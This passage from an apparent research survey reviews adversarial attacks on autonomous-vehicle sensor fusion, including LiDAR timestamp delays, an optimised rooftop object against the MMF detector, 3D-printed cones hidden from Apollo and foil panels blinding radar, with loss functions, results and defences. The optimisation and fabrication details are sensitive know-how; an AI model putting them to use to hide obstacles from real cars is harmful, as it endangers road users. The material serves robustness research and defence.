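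Attacks without physical limits are still informative, because a model that resists an attacker who can change any pixel will also resist one who can only print a sticker. But a model that fails against the first attacker may still resist the second, so a success rate of 94% mainly shows that AVOD's architecture doesn't guarantee robustness.

### When one sensor's data arrive late

An attacker can also make one sensor's data wrong by delivering it late. Every image and point cloud is still a real recording, so there is no doubt that real surfaces could produce it, but the attacker needs access to the car's internal network. Delays also occur without an attacker. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) lists processing delays, system latencies and hardware constraints among the causes.

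*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a timing attack called DejaVu. A fusion system pairs each image with the LiDAR sweep whose timestamp is closest. If an attacker falsifies timestamps or resends old sweeps with new timestamps, the system pairs data from different moments with no indication of an error.

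The accuracy of MVX-Net, which attaches image features to LiDAR points, hardly changed when its images arrived up to five frames late. A LiDAR delay of one frame cut its mAP on KITTI from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars, from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians and from 73.2 to 32.9 for cyclists. For BEVFusion on nuScenes, a one-frame LiDAR delay cut the score for cars from 88.8 to 30.5, while the same camera delay reduced it by about 7%. *Sync or Sink?* (2024) had found the same imbalance in another test of camera-LiDAR fusion.

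Much of MVX-Net's fall from 84.1 to 9.7 probably comes from the way KITTI scores boxes. A KITTI frame lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres. If a four-metre box lags 1.4 metres behind the car, its IoU with the true box is about 0.48. That is below the 0.7 threshold used in MVX-Net's own KITTI results, so the box counts as a miss. Shahriar and colleagues' example images show boxes where objects used to be, along with some objects that the model missed altogether. A pedestrian moves much less in a tenth of a second, which may be why pedestrian scores fell less.

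Delaying both sensors by one frame hurt BEVFusion more than delaying the LiDAR alone, and its score for cars dropped to 9.6. The sensors agreed when both were delayed, so the main harm seems to come from the old data rather than from disagreement between them. BEVFusion had apparently been using the current image to correct some of the LiDAR's outdated positions.

Tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, depended more on the camera than on LiDAR, the reverse of detection. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered a fusion tracker's standard accuracy score by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered it by only 1.4%, because the sequence stayed intact, but random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5%. A car that detects objects mainly by LiDAR and tracks them mainly by camera is therefore vulnerable to delays in either sensor.

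Shahriar and colleagues also replayed old LiDAR sweeps to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They haven't tried the attack on a real car. As a countermeasure, they trained a detector to flag when image and LiDAR features no longer match over three consecutive messages. It caught constant delays well but was weaker against random ones, which look more like normal jitter.

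*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares how four fusion algorithms handle delayed sensor data in four kinds of traffic. One fuses raw data (data-level fusion), one fuses features, one merges finished bounding boxes, and one uses the first sensor's result to filter the second sensor's data. All four got worse as the delay grew, and all were more sensitive to late LiDAR data than to late images. Data-level fusion tolerated delay best.

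That is one algorithm per design, so the advantage may come from the particular model. It also doesn't extend to every model called early fusion. Shahriar and colleagues use that label for MVX-Net, whose score for cars fell by nearly nine tenths when a single LiDAR sweep was late. Measuring the delay can also be complicated. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, describe a system that averages the boxes from two successive images, taken 100 milliseconds apart, before merging them with those from one LiDAR sweep. Under the older definition, which measures every sample against one ideal moment, this system has a misalignment of 50 milliseconds even when it is working perfectly.

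## A textured object on a car roof against the MMF detector

A solid object in the street appears in both the image and the point cloud, so an attacker who chooses its shape and colours can attack both sensors at once. James Tu, Huichen Li and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021). They put an object on the roofs of cars in recorded scenes and optimised it until a fusion model stopped detecting many of the cars. They also attacked a LiDAR-only detector with a rooftop object, so their study is the most direct test of whether adding a camera makes a detector harder to fool.

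They concluded that the camera makes the MMF detector easier to fool. Their results on one dataset support this well, but the difference on the other is too small to mean much.

### The earlier attack on LiDAR alone

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* to attack detectors that use only LiDAR. They chose the roof because gravity holds an object there, other vehicles rarely block it from view, and drivers already carry furniture and canoes that way. They optimised a single shape to work on any car in any scene.

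The object's success rate depended heavily on the detector. On KITTI, it hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had detected. PIXOR converts the point cloud into a grid and looks for cars from above. Objects optimised against PointPillars and PointRCNN hid 57.5% and 32.3% of cars respectively. Against PointRCNN, the success rate was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance. PointRCNN proposes a box for every LiDAR point, so a nearby car, which returns many points, produces more proposals than the object can suppress.

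An ordinary, unoptimised couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR. Moving points on the couch's surface by at most three centimetres raised this to 68.6%, and a classifier still recognised it as a couch. PIXOR seems to be vulnerable partly because its training data included few cars with something on the roof. When Tu, Ren and colleagues retrained it with random shapes on car roofs and optimised a new object against the retrained model, the attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, and the detector lost no accuracy on clean data.

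Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, repeated the 2020 attack on five LiDAR-only detectors and got much smaller numbers. Their percentages are relative drops in average precision, while the 2020 figures are shares of cars hidden, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. The optimised object lowered PointPillars' score for boxes seen from above by 12.2%, and a plain sphere lowered it by 7.1%. On another detector, PV-RCNN, the plain sphere did more damage than the optimised object (6.5% against 2.3%). Some of the damage therefore comes from having any large object on the roof, so an attack needs to be compared with an unoptimised object of similar size. With a better loss function, the team increased the drop for PointPillars to 23.6%. They also 3D-printed an object that worked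 against a real LiDAR on a small car.

Newer LiDAR-only detectors may not be a stronger baseline. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found that recent models are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as older ones.

### How MMF uses the image

For the fusion model, Tu, Li and colleagues used MMF, a detector that Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Multi-Sensor Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, designed. It performs feature-level fusion on a bird's-eye-view grid. One network extracts features from the image and another extracts them from the point cloud. MMF then fills each cell of the grid as follows:

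1. It finds the LiDAR point nearest to the cell.
2. It projects that point into the image and takes the image features at that position.
3. A small network processes those features together with the distance between the point and the cell.
4. MMF adds the result to the cell's LiDAR features.

The operation comes from an earlier detector by the same group. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Continuous Fusion for Multi-Sensor 3D Object Detection*, write the image contribution to cell i as

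hᵢ = Σⱼ MLP( fⱼ , xⱼ − xᵢ )

where j runs over the nearest LiDAR points, fⱼ is the image feature at point j's projection, xⱼ − xᵢ is the offset from the cell to the point, and MLP is the small network.

MMF starts from the grid and uses LiDAR points to look up the corresponding pixels, whereas BEVFusion estimates a depth for every pixel and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight. The full MMF design also estimates depths for pixels without a LiDAR point and treats them as extra points. LiDAR in MMF therefore supplies its own features and determines where the image features go.

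This probably makes the roof a particularly good place for an attack. Seen from above, an object on the roof occupies the same cells as the car. For many of those cells, the nearest LiDAR point will be on the object, so MMF will look up the object's pixels instead of the car's. The image features for the middle of the car will then come from the attacker's texture.

### Putting one object into two recordings

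The object starts as a sphere made of 320 triangles with 162 corners. The optimiser can move each corner and set a 5-by-5 grid of colours on each triangle, so it can adjust 486 numbers for the shape and 24,000 for the colours.

To test the object on a car, Tu, Li and colleagues edit the recorded scene in five steps:

1. They fit a model of a car body to the car's LiDAR points, treat its top 20 centimetres as the roof, and place the object at the centre, facing the way the car faces.
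2. They send out simulated rays at the same angles as the real LiDAR's pulses, calculate where each ray hits the object, and add those points to the sweep.
3. They draw the object into the photograph using the calibration of the camera that took it, with light from one direction to imitate the sun.
4. They remove whatever should be hidden. If a ray hits both the object and something else, they keep the closer point. For the photograph, a separate network estimates a depth for every pixel, and they discard the parts of the object that lie behind something nearer.
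5. They run MMF on the edited image and sweep, and calculate how each corner and colour of the object affected the result.

The fifth step requires gradients through the whole simulation. For LiDAR this is fairly simple, because moving a triangle slightly changes the distance at which a ray hits it. It is harder with ordinary computer graphics, where a pixel either shows a triangle or doesn't, so a small movement usually leaves the pixel unchanged but sometimes changes it abruptly. Tu, Li and colleagues used a soft renderer, in which triangles also slightly influence pixels they don't quite cover, and even hidden corners receive a gradient.

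The object therefore has the same position and size in both recordings. The simulation still leaves out shadows, transparency and reflective materials, and Tu, Li and colleagues did not build a physical version of the object.

### What the attack optimises

To hide the car, the optimiser minimises

L_fn = Σ −IoU(b, b\*) · log(1 − score(b))

The sum runs over every candidate box b that overlaps the car's true box b\* and has a score above 0.1. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8 with the car adds 1.84 to the loss at a score of 0.9, 0.55 at a score of 0.5, and 0.08 at a score of 0.1. The loss therefore gives the most weight to confident, well-placed boxes. As with AVOD, suppressing only the best box would not be enough.

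To create phantoms, it minimises

L_fp = Σ log(1 − score(b))

over candidates that overlap no real object. This term falls as the scores rise, and it falls fastest for boxes that already score highly. That favours turning a few promising candidates into phantoms over raising all of them slightly.

A third term keeps the surface smooth:

L_lap = Σ ‖δᵢ‖²

where δᵢ is the offset of corner i from the average position of its neighbours. A corner that sticks out twice as far costs four times as much, so the optimiser avoids spikes. The full objective is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over all the cars in the training data to make the attack universal.

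The object also has to fit inside a box 1.6 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre tall, so it can be nearly as wide as the car beneath it. Another 2021 paper on rooftop attacks, *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, kept its objects under 1.2 metres in length and width and 0.8 metres in height, which is less than half the volume. Tu, Li and colleagues found that the attack got stronger as they relaxed the size limit.

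These limits don't guarantee that anyone could build the object or drive with it on the roof. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues argue that a size box and a smoothness term don't adequately capture physical feasibility, and that the field needs better constraints.

### Attacking through one sensor

Tu, Li and colleagues also investigated which sensor was responsible for the failures. They switched off the gradient to one branch of the network but kept the object in both the LiDAR and camera recordings, because a real object that reflects laser pulses is also visible to a camera.

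When the attack targets LiDAR, the optimiser changes the object's shape based only on how this affects the LiDAR features. The object still appears in the camera image, but its appearance is not designed to fool the camera. When the attack targets the image, the optimiser uses only the effect on the image features. It can still change the shape, because the object's outline affects the image, and those changes also move the LiDAR points.

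A car counted as detected if some output box had an IoU above 0.7 with it. The first results column below gives the share of previously detected cars that the object hid. The second gives the share of attempts that created at least one phantom. A box counted as a phantom if it had an IoU below 0.3 with every real object and overlapped no box that the detector had reported before the attack. The last column gives the overall ASR, the share of attempts that hid the car or created a phantom.

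| KITTI | Cars hidden | Phantom created | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-only model, optimised shape | 31.85% | 4.84% | 33.23% |
| Fusion model, random object | 5.68% | 2.01% | 7.64% |
| Fusion model, LiDAR targeted | 7.99% | 2.36% | 10.11% |
| Fusion model, image targeted | 26.06% | 3.40% | 28.43% |
| Fusion model, both targeted | 32.76% | 4.38% | 34.68% |

They repeated the experiment on Xenith, a larger dataset from self-driving cars in North American cities. It has 77,818 vehicles, compared with 12,284 in their KITTI data.

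| Xenith | Cars hidden | Phantom created | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-only model, optimised shape | 23.80% | 10.70% | 32.60% |
| Fusion model, random object | 5.06% | 4.15% | 9.17% |
| Fusion model, LiDAR targeted | 9.52% | 6.21% | 15.33% |
| Fusion model, image targeted | 42.81% | 10.78% | 49.59% |
| Fusion model, both targeted | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% |

### Does the camera make the detector more vulnerable?

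Adding the camera makes attacks through LiDAR much less successful. It cut the success rate from 33.23% to 10.11% on KITTI, only 2.47 percentage points above the rate for a random object, and from 32.60% to 15.33% on Xenith. The object's shape may still disrupt the LiDAR branch, but the camera image shows a car underneath, which is usually enough to keep the car's score high. Wang and colleagues had usually found the same pattern when they changed one sensor's data.

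But an attacker who builds an object can also paint it, so it is better to compare the strongest attack on each model. On KITTI, the ASR of that attack is 34.68% for the fusion model and 33.23% for the LiDAR-only model. This gap of 1.45 points is weak evidence that adding the camera made the model less robust, because training the same detector twice can produce a larger difference. Tu, Ren and colleagues trained PIXOR from two random starting points and optimised an object against each version, and the success rates were 77.3% and 72.1%.

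The Xenith results support the stronger claim because the gap is 17 points overall and 19 points for hidden cars, which is hard to explain by chance in training.

The gap might still be misleading if the fusion model detected many more cars to begin with, because success rates leave out cars that a detector already missed. On KITTI, this could easily reverse the ranking. If the fusion model detected just 1.4% more cars than the LiDAR-only model on clean data, it would detect at least as many under attack. On Xenith, it would need to have detected 34% more, which would mean that the LiDAR-only model missed at least a quarter of the cars. Adding a camera rarely improves detection by that much, so on Xenith the fusion model very likely detected fewer cars under attack, not just a smaller share.

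The camera made the detector clearly more vulnerable on Xenith but made little difference on KITTI. Tu, Li and colleagues don't explain why. The two versions of MMF learned from different data, recorded with different cameras, and the Xenith version may have come to rely more on the image. The attack results fit this explanation. On Xenith, targeting the image alone worked as well as targeting both sensors (49.59% and 49.76%), while on KITTI it was 6 percentage points less successful.

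Tu, Li and colleagues also report testing a random object on the fusion model but not on the LiDAR-only model. A plain sphere did a lot of damage in the experiments of Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, so part of the LiDAR-only model's 33% may have nothing to do with optimisation. This doesn't change which model failed more often, but it makes it hard to say how much each model is affected by the optimisation rather than by having an unusual object on the roof.

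The image is the easier route for the attack. Tu, Li and colleagues attribute this to fragile image features, but the attacker also has far more to adjust in the image. The object's colours account for about 50 times as many adjustable numbers as its shape. By a rough calculation, one side of the largest allowed object at 40 metres would cover about 500 pixels in a KITTI photograph but return only about 45 laser points. The attacker can influence three colour values in each pixel, while the object's size limits how far the attacker can move the laser points.

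Models that combine a camera with radar instead of LiDAR can show a similar imbalance. Zhou (2026) tested five such models in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* and found that moderate attacks on the camera severely degraded their performance.

A fusion model can also depend on the camera by design. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021) describes a rooftop attack on a detector that searches the point cloud only where an image detector has found an object. Attacking both sensors reduced its accuracy by nearly 73%, which is not comparable with the success rates for MMF.

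### How well the object works on another dataset

An attacker may not have access to the exact model in a car, so Tu, Li and colleagues tested the object made for each dataset against the MMF model trained on the other. The architecture stayed the same, but the trained parameters, the camera and the surroundings changed.

| Object optimised on | Tested on | Cars hidden | Phantom created | Overall ASR |
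|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 32.76% | 4.38% | 34.68% |
| Xenith | KITTI | 12.64% | 6.12% | 18.22% |
| Xenith | Xenith | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% |
| KITTI | Xenith | 14.20% | 2.86% | 16.88% |

The transferred object's success rate fell by about half on KITTI and two thirds on Xenith. It still succeeded roughly twice as often as a random object on both datasets. It also beat an object optimised through the target model's own LiDAR branch, although only narrowly on Xenith (16.88% against 15.33%).

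The Xenith object created more phantoms on KITTI than the KITTI object did, but the KITTI object created fewer phantoms on Xenith than a random object did. With only one object per dataset, it's hard to say whether this uneven transfer is a general pattern.

These tests provide little evidence of how well the object would work against a different architecture. In the LiDAR-only experiments, transfer between architectures was very uneven. An object optimised against PointPillars hid 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, but one optimised against PIXOR hid only 8.2% from PointPillars.

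### Phantoms far from the object

The object sometimes caused MMF to report a car tens of metres away from it. Tu, Li and colleagues trace this to the step in which MMF looks up image features for each cell.

Suppose the object is 10 metres away, and a laser pulse passes just beside it and hits a wall 60 metres away. The LiDAR records the distance to the wall correctly. When MMF projects that point into the image, the point lands perhaps five pixels outside the object's outline, even though the wall is 50 metres behind the object. On a KITTI photograph, five pixels correspond to about 40 centimetres at the distance of the wall.

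MMF can then assign the object's image features to points on the wall, for two reasons. First, each image feature summarises a neighbourhood of pixels, so the object affects features beyond its own outline. Second, the projection can be slightly wrong because the car moves between the camera exposure and many of the laser measurements. An error of a few pixels is enough to match a point on the wall with a pixel on the object.

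MMF adds these features to the grid cell at the wall, 60 metres away. Few laser pulses reach that far, so the LiDAR features there may be weak, and Tu, Li and colleagues' visualisations show the strong image features dominating the sum. The sparse points probably also spread the error, because every cell takes its image features from the nearest LiDAR point, and where points are far apart, one wrong match can affect several cells.

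An attacker could therefore produce a phantom without putting anything where it appears.

However, fusion did not make phantoms much more common. On Xenith, the strongest attack created them in 11.77% of attempts against the fusion model and 10.70% against the LiDAR-only model. On KITTI, the fusion model had slightly fewer phantoms than the LiDAR-only model. Adding the camera seems to have affected where phantoms can appear more than how often they appear, but the evidence about location comes from visual examples, not a count of phantoms by distance.

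### Training MMF to resist the object

Tu, Li and colleagues tried three defences on Xenith. The simplest was to compress each photograph as a JPEG, which removes fine detail, before passing it to the network. The other two used adversarial training. Optimising a new object for every training step would take far too long, so they kept a single object throughout and updated it five times for each update to the model. One of these two defences also added feature denoising, which uses layers in the image network to replace each feature with a weighted average of features from across the image. This averaging can dilute an unusual feature that appears in only one place.

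| Defence | Cars hidden | Phantom created | Overall ASR | Average precision, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% | 84.64% |
| JPEG compression | 43.19% | 9.45% | 49.60% | 84.52% |
| Adversarial training | 7.83% | 8.29% | 14.97% | 84.16% |
| Adversarial training and denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 10.82% | 83.97% |

JPEG compression gave almost no protection against the attack. Tu, Li and colleagues suspect that a universal object can't rely on the fine detail that compression removes, because it has to work at many distances and angles.

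Adversarial training worked much better than it had for AVOD and lowered accuracy by only about half a point. With denoising, the attack hid 3.57% of cars, fewer than a random object hid from the undefended model. This is probably partly because the threat is narrower. MMF only has to learn that a car with a strange object on its roof is still a car, whereas AVOD had to withstand changes to any pixel in the image. The training object also appeared in both sensors' data, so MMF couldn't become robust just by relying more on one sensor, as the YOLO fusion models may have done.

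The main limitation of adversarial training is that, as Tu, Li and colleagues warn, it is specific to the attack used in training and may not generalise to others. A model adversarially trained on rooftop objects may still fail when the adversarial pattern is on the road or the back of a truck.

The best defence removed more than nine tenths of the successful hiding attacks but only about a third of the phantoms. Training can teach MMF to give suspicious image features less weight, but it doesn't change which pixel the projection assigns to each LiDAR point. If the assignment is wrong, a distant cell still receives features that belong to something else. The network could learn to give less weight to all image features at long range, but that is where LiDAR points are sparsest and the camera has the most to add. Tu, Li and colleagues think the solution is a fusion step that accounts for the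 scene's geometry, its context and the time of each laser measurement when it matches points with pixels.

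## Objects built and tested on real sensors: the Apollo obstacle and a three-sensor attack

The rooftop object existed only as a computer model, and it fooled MMF, a detector that combines the two sensors' features inside one network. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) 3D-printed their objects and recorded them with real sensors. They targeted decision-level fusion, which should be harder to attack because each sensor has its own complete detector, and an attacker who wants to hide something may have to fool both.

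### Apollo's two detectors

The targets were Autoware and Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Both use hand-written rules to match the two detectors' results and decide which takes priority. Cao and colleagues think industry may prefer this arrangement because engineers can swap one detector without touching the other, trace errors more easily and write safety rules directly into the code.

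In the study by Cao and colleagues, the attacker leaves an object in the lane and wants the car to drive into it without detecting it. The researchers changed the object's shape, which affects both the LiDAR and camera data. If part of a traffic cone's surface moves by a centimetre, the laser pulses hit it in slightly different places, and the cone's outline and shading in the photograph change too. Stickers and paint would not have affected the LiDAR detector, and nobody had shown that aiming a laser at the LiDAR also fools a camera-based detector.

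The researchers could also have changed the colours, but chose not to because a strange pattern would attract attention and is hard to print accurately. Their attack is therefore a harder test of the camera side than the rooftop attack, whose optimiser could also adjust colours.

The optimiser looks for a shape S′, close to the normal shape S, that minimises

average over t of [ C_lidar(t(S′)) + C_cam(t(S′)) ] + λ · R(S′, S)

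Here t is a placement of the object on the road, and C_lidar and C_cam are the two detectors' confidence scores at the object's position. R penalises rough surfaces and any part that would lie below the road, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In most experiments, no corner of the shape could move more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

This formula omits the merging rule, which has no usable gradient. The attacker doesn't need a gradient for the rule, because if neither detector reports the object, there is nothing for any rule to merge.

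### Finding a gradient through the LiDAR grid

Apollo's software divides the space around the car into cells and computes a few numbers for each cell, such as how many points it contains, how high they are and how strongly they reflected the laser. The LiDAR network receives these numbers instead of the raw points. This conversion blocks the optimiser, much as ordinary computer graphics did in the rooftop attack. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to move the surface.

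Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a weight between 0 and 1. A standard way to do this divides each point among the eight nearest cells:

weight = (1 − d_x/L) · (1 − d_y/W) · (1 − d_z/H)

L, W and H are the dimensions of a cell, and d_x, d_y and d_z are the distances from the point to the cell's centre along each axis. In their example, the cells are cubes with sides of length 1, and the point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of its own cell. The weight is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, so only about half the point counts towards that cell. A shape optimised on these approximate counts may fail on the real ones.

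They therefore replaced each distance d_x with

L/2 + (L/2) · tanh( μ · (d_x − L/2) )

and did the same for the other two axes. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and μ sets how steep it is. With a steep curve, the expression is close to zero while the point is inside the cell and close to L once it is outside. The point in the example now gets a weight of about 1.0 in its own cell. Near a border the curve still slopes, so the optimiser can tell that a small push would move the point into the next cell. Adding up the weights gives the count, and a weighted average gives the mean height.

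The attack worked in all 20 test scenes at the chosen steepness μ, but its success rate fell to 75% when μ was ten times smaller and to 60% when it was ten times larger. This is probably because a shallow curve gives inaccurate counts, while a very steep one leaves almost every point without a gradient.

As a check, Cao and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients and instead tries many shapes, keeps the best and recombines them. It succeeded in 9% of scenes after 2,000 shapes per scene, compared with 100% for the gradient method after 1,000. A detector can therefore appear robust just because part of its software hides the gradient from the attacker.

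### How often the objects disappeared

The digital tests used 100 KITTI scenes for each type of object. Cao and colleagues chose scenes in which the detectors always found the normal object, and placed it 7 metres ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the altered object.

| LiDAR detector | Camera detector | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
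|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | not tested | 91% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 (Autoware) | not tested | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 (Autoware) | not tested | 100% | 97% |

These rates are far above the 33% and 43% of cars that the rooftop object hid from MMF, but the task was easier in two ways. Here the attacker designs every surface that the sensors record, whereas the rooftop object had to hide a car that still reflected laser pulses and looked like a car. Cao and colleagues also optimised a shape for each scene, assuming that the attacker can record the chosen road beforehand, while the rooftop object had to work on any car in any scene.

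The attack works because the cone's shape was optimised. Random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. When the surface could move by at most 1 centimetre instead of 2, the optimised cone still succeeded in 93% of scenes, and at half a centimetre it succeeded in 76%. In a survey of 105 people, about 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, and about as many accepted the unaltered one.

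Averaging over placements raised the cone's success rate between 5 and 35 metres from about 80% to about 96%. The sideways offset in this test was at most 10 centimetres, so the result applies mainly to a car that keeps to the middle of its lane. About 75% of the toy-car attacks still worked when tested on a different pair of detectors from the one they were optimised against.

### The printed objects

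Two tests used real objects. In the first, the team drove a vehicle with a roof-mounted 64-beam LiDAR around a printed 75-centimetre cube. The then-latest version of Apollo's LiDAR detector found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames, but found the adversarial cube in only 1 of 108. In an earlier LiDAR-only study, *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Apollo also missed a printed object in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car.

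The team lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera, so they built a road in the laboratory at about one-seventh scale and recorded small printed cones with a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. They scaled the laser points up to full size in software before passing them to the detectors.

| Detectors | Normal cone detected | Adversarial cone missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 LiDAR and camera | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
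| Apollo 2.5 LiDAR, Apollo 5.5 camera | 16 of 20 positions | 17 of 20 positions |

The second row is a transfer test, because they had optimised the cone against the newer LiDAR detector.

This is good evidence that the effect survives printing and real noise in both sensors at once, but weaker evidence about how the attack would work in driving. The attack succeeded at 18 of 20 positions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. All the positions lay within a small patch that corresponds to 3 to 3.5 metres in front of a real car, which Cao and colleagues chose because the detectors found the normal cone most reliably there. A car at 25 miles per hour would have to detect the cone from at least twice that distance to stop in time.

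To test how missing a cone affects the whole system, the researchers put a digital model of the adversarial cone into a driving simulator, with Apollo driving a car at 30 kilometres an hour on a single-lane road. Apollo stopped for the normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the adversarial one in all 100. Neither detector found the adversarial cone in any frame. The runs differed only in small timing and steering variations, so they were nearly the same situation repeated 100 times. The collision rate measures how completely perception failed, not how dangerous the crash would be, since an ordinary cone does little damage to a car.

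### Defending one detector

If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both detectors, so strengthening just one would stop the attack. Cao and colleagues tried strengthening the camera detector, and also tried cleaning up the input to both sensors.

Of four ways to simplify the input, median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, worked best. It lowered the adversarial cone's success rate to 66% without making the detectors miss the normal cone. JPEG compression, reducing the number of distinct values, and passing the image through a network that reconstructs it were less effective. None of the tests used an attack optimised with the smoothing in place, and Cao and colleagues note that attackers in other settings have beaten all these methods by taking them into account.

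Cao and colleagues could retrain only YOLOv3, because Baidu doesn't release the training data for Apollo's models. Adding adversarial examples to YOLOv3's training data reduced the adversarial bench's success rate to 69%. A form of adversarial training that generated new attacks during training left it at 95%, although adversarial training had worked well for MMF. The training attacks probably explain the difference. To save time, Cao and colleagues gave the optimiser only two steps per object, which they suspect was too few to produce objects useful for training. MMF was trained against a single object that kept improving throughout.

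### What a second complete detector is worth

Cao and colleagues don't report how often an object succeeds when it has to fool only one of the detectors. The toy car fooled both detectors in 91% of scenes, and the cone and the bench did so in all of them. Having to fool a second detector therefore lowered the attack's success rate by at most 9 percentage points for the toy car, and not at all for the cone or the bench.

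This applies to an accept-if-either rule. A rule that requires agreement would have made the attack easier. Decision-level fusion also simplified the attack, because the attacker could add the separate scores without modeling how one sensor's features influence the other's.

An accept-if-either rule still protects against a sticker that fools only the camera. The Apollo results show that this protection fails when one object fools both detectors. Cao and colleagues tested no fusion network, so their results can't be used to judge whether decision-level fusion is more or less robust than feature-level fusion.

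### Hiding a car from LiDAR, camera and radar

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a defence, but warned that an object's shape might affect radar too. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on all three sensors. It uses cardboard panels with a metal foil and a printed colour pattern, and is meant to hide a car from a self-driving car approaching from behind. In the main test, two drones held the panels near the target car. In another, the researchers fixed the panels to the car and disguised them as advertising.

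Each part of the panel affects a different sensor:

- The colour pattern lowers the camera detector's confidence, like an ordinary adversarial patch.
- The panel reflects laser pulses and blocks others, which adds and removes LiDAR points at places where the LiDAR detector is sensitive to them.
- The foil acts on radar, which sends out radio waves and registers an object when the echo is stronger than a threshold based on background noise. Smooth metal reflects these waves like a mirror, so a tilted panel sends part of the energy away from the receiver. The car's echo can then fall below the threshold even though most of the car is uncovered.

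Lowering the radar's threshold would help only up to a point, because echoes from trees, buildings and lamp posts would start to cause false alarms.

The optimisation minimises the sum of the three detectors' confidence scores, plus a penalty for the number and total area of the panels. Zhu and colleagues first measured how each property of a panel affects the sensors. Location had a large effect on all three, tilt affected mainly the radar, and colour affected only the camera. They could therefore search for good locations first, then adjust colours and tilt by gradient descent without changing the LiDAR result much. Finally, they removed parts of the panels that contributed little.

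For the road test, they mounted a 32-beam LiDAR, a camera and a radar on a full-size car and drove it from 30 metres to 5 metres away from the target. The system used decision-level fusion, with the LiDAR detector PointPillars, the camera detector YOLOv3 and a conventional radar detector. The system counted the target as detected if any one sensor found it. The two panels totalled about a quarter of a square metre, roughly a tenth of the area of the back of an ordinary car.

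| Share of frames in which the target was detected | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, no panels (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% | not reported |
| Road, panels on drones (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Road, panels disguised as advertising (138 frames) | 6% | 1% | 0% | not reported |
| KITTI, 100 scenes with simulated radar | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

No sensor detected the car until it was within 15 metres. Between 10 and 5 metres, the LiDAR detected it in 9% of frames, the camera in 16%, and at least one of them in 24%. Independent failures would produce the same combined rate (1 − 0.91 × 0.84 ≈ 0.24), so redundancy still worked as intended at short range, but each sensor was too unreliable for combining them to be enough. Driving software also tends to ignore an object that appears in only a few scattered frames, to avoid braking for false alarms. When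 Zhu and colleagues fed the recorded detections into Apollo's planning software, the planned path ended in a collision in both test scenes. Without the panels, the self-driving car stopped 8 metres short.

The results barely changed at speeds from 5 to 20 miles per hour, with another vehicle passing, or when the car approached from slightly to one side. But they come from repeated drives in two places that the attackers had selected and simulated in advance, and neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical. Zhu and colleagues compared the panels only with an empty road scene, not with plain panels, so the road test doesn't show how much of the effect came from optimisation. The KITTI experiment provides some of that evidence. Panels with optimised colours and tilt hid the car in 1% of scenes when their locations were random, and in 94% when their locations were optimised too.

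### Did the third sensor help?

Radar helped a great deal against an attack that was not designed to fool it. Zhu and colleagues ran the rooftop attack on the same KITTI scenes. The LiDAR detector still found 51% of the cars and the camera detector found 1%, so without radar the attack would have hidden 48% or 49% of the cars from both sensors. The object had no effect on the simulated radar, which found every car, so adding radar reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

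Radar contributed almost nothing against the panels. On the road it detected the target in none of the frames, so the fused result would have been the same without it. A third sensor therefore forces the attacker to find an object that works on all three, but it adds no protection once someone has found one. Such an object is harder to use than a single printed cone because it must be positioned and angled correctly around the target, but it needs no special material or electronics.

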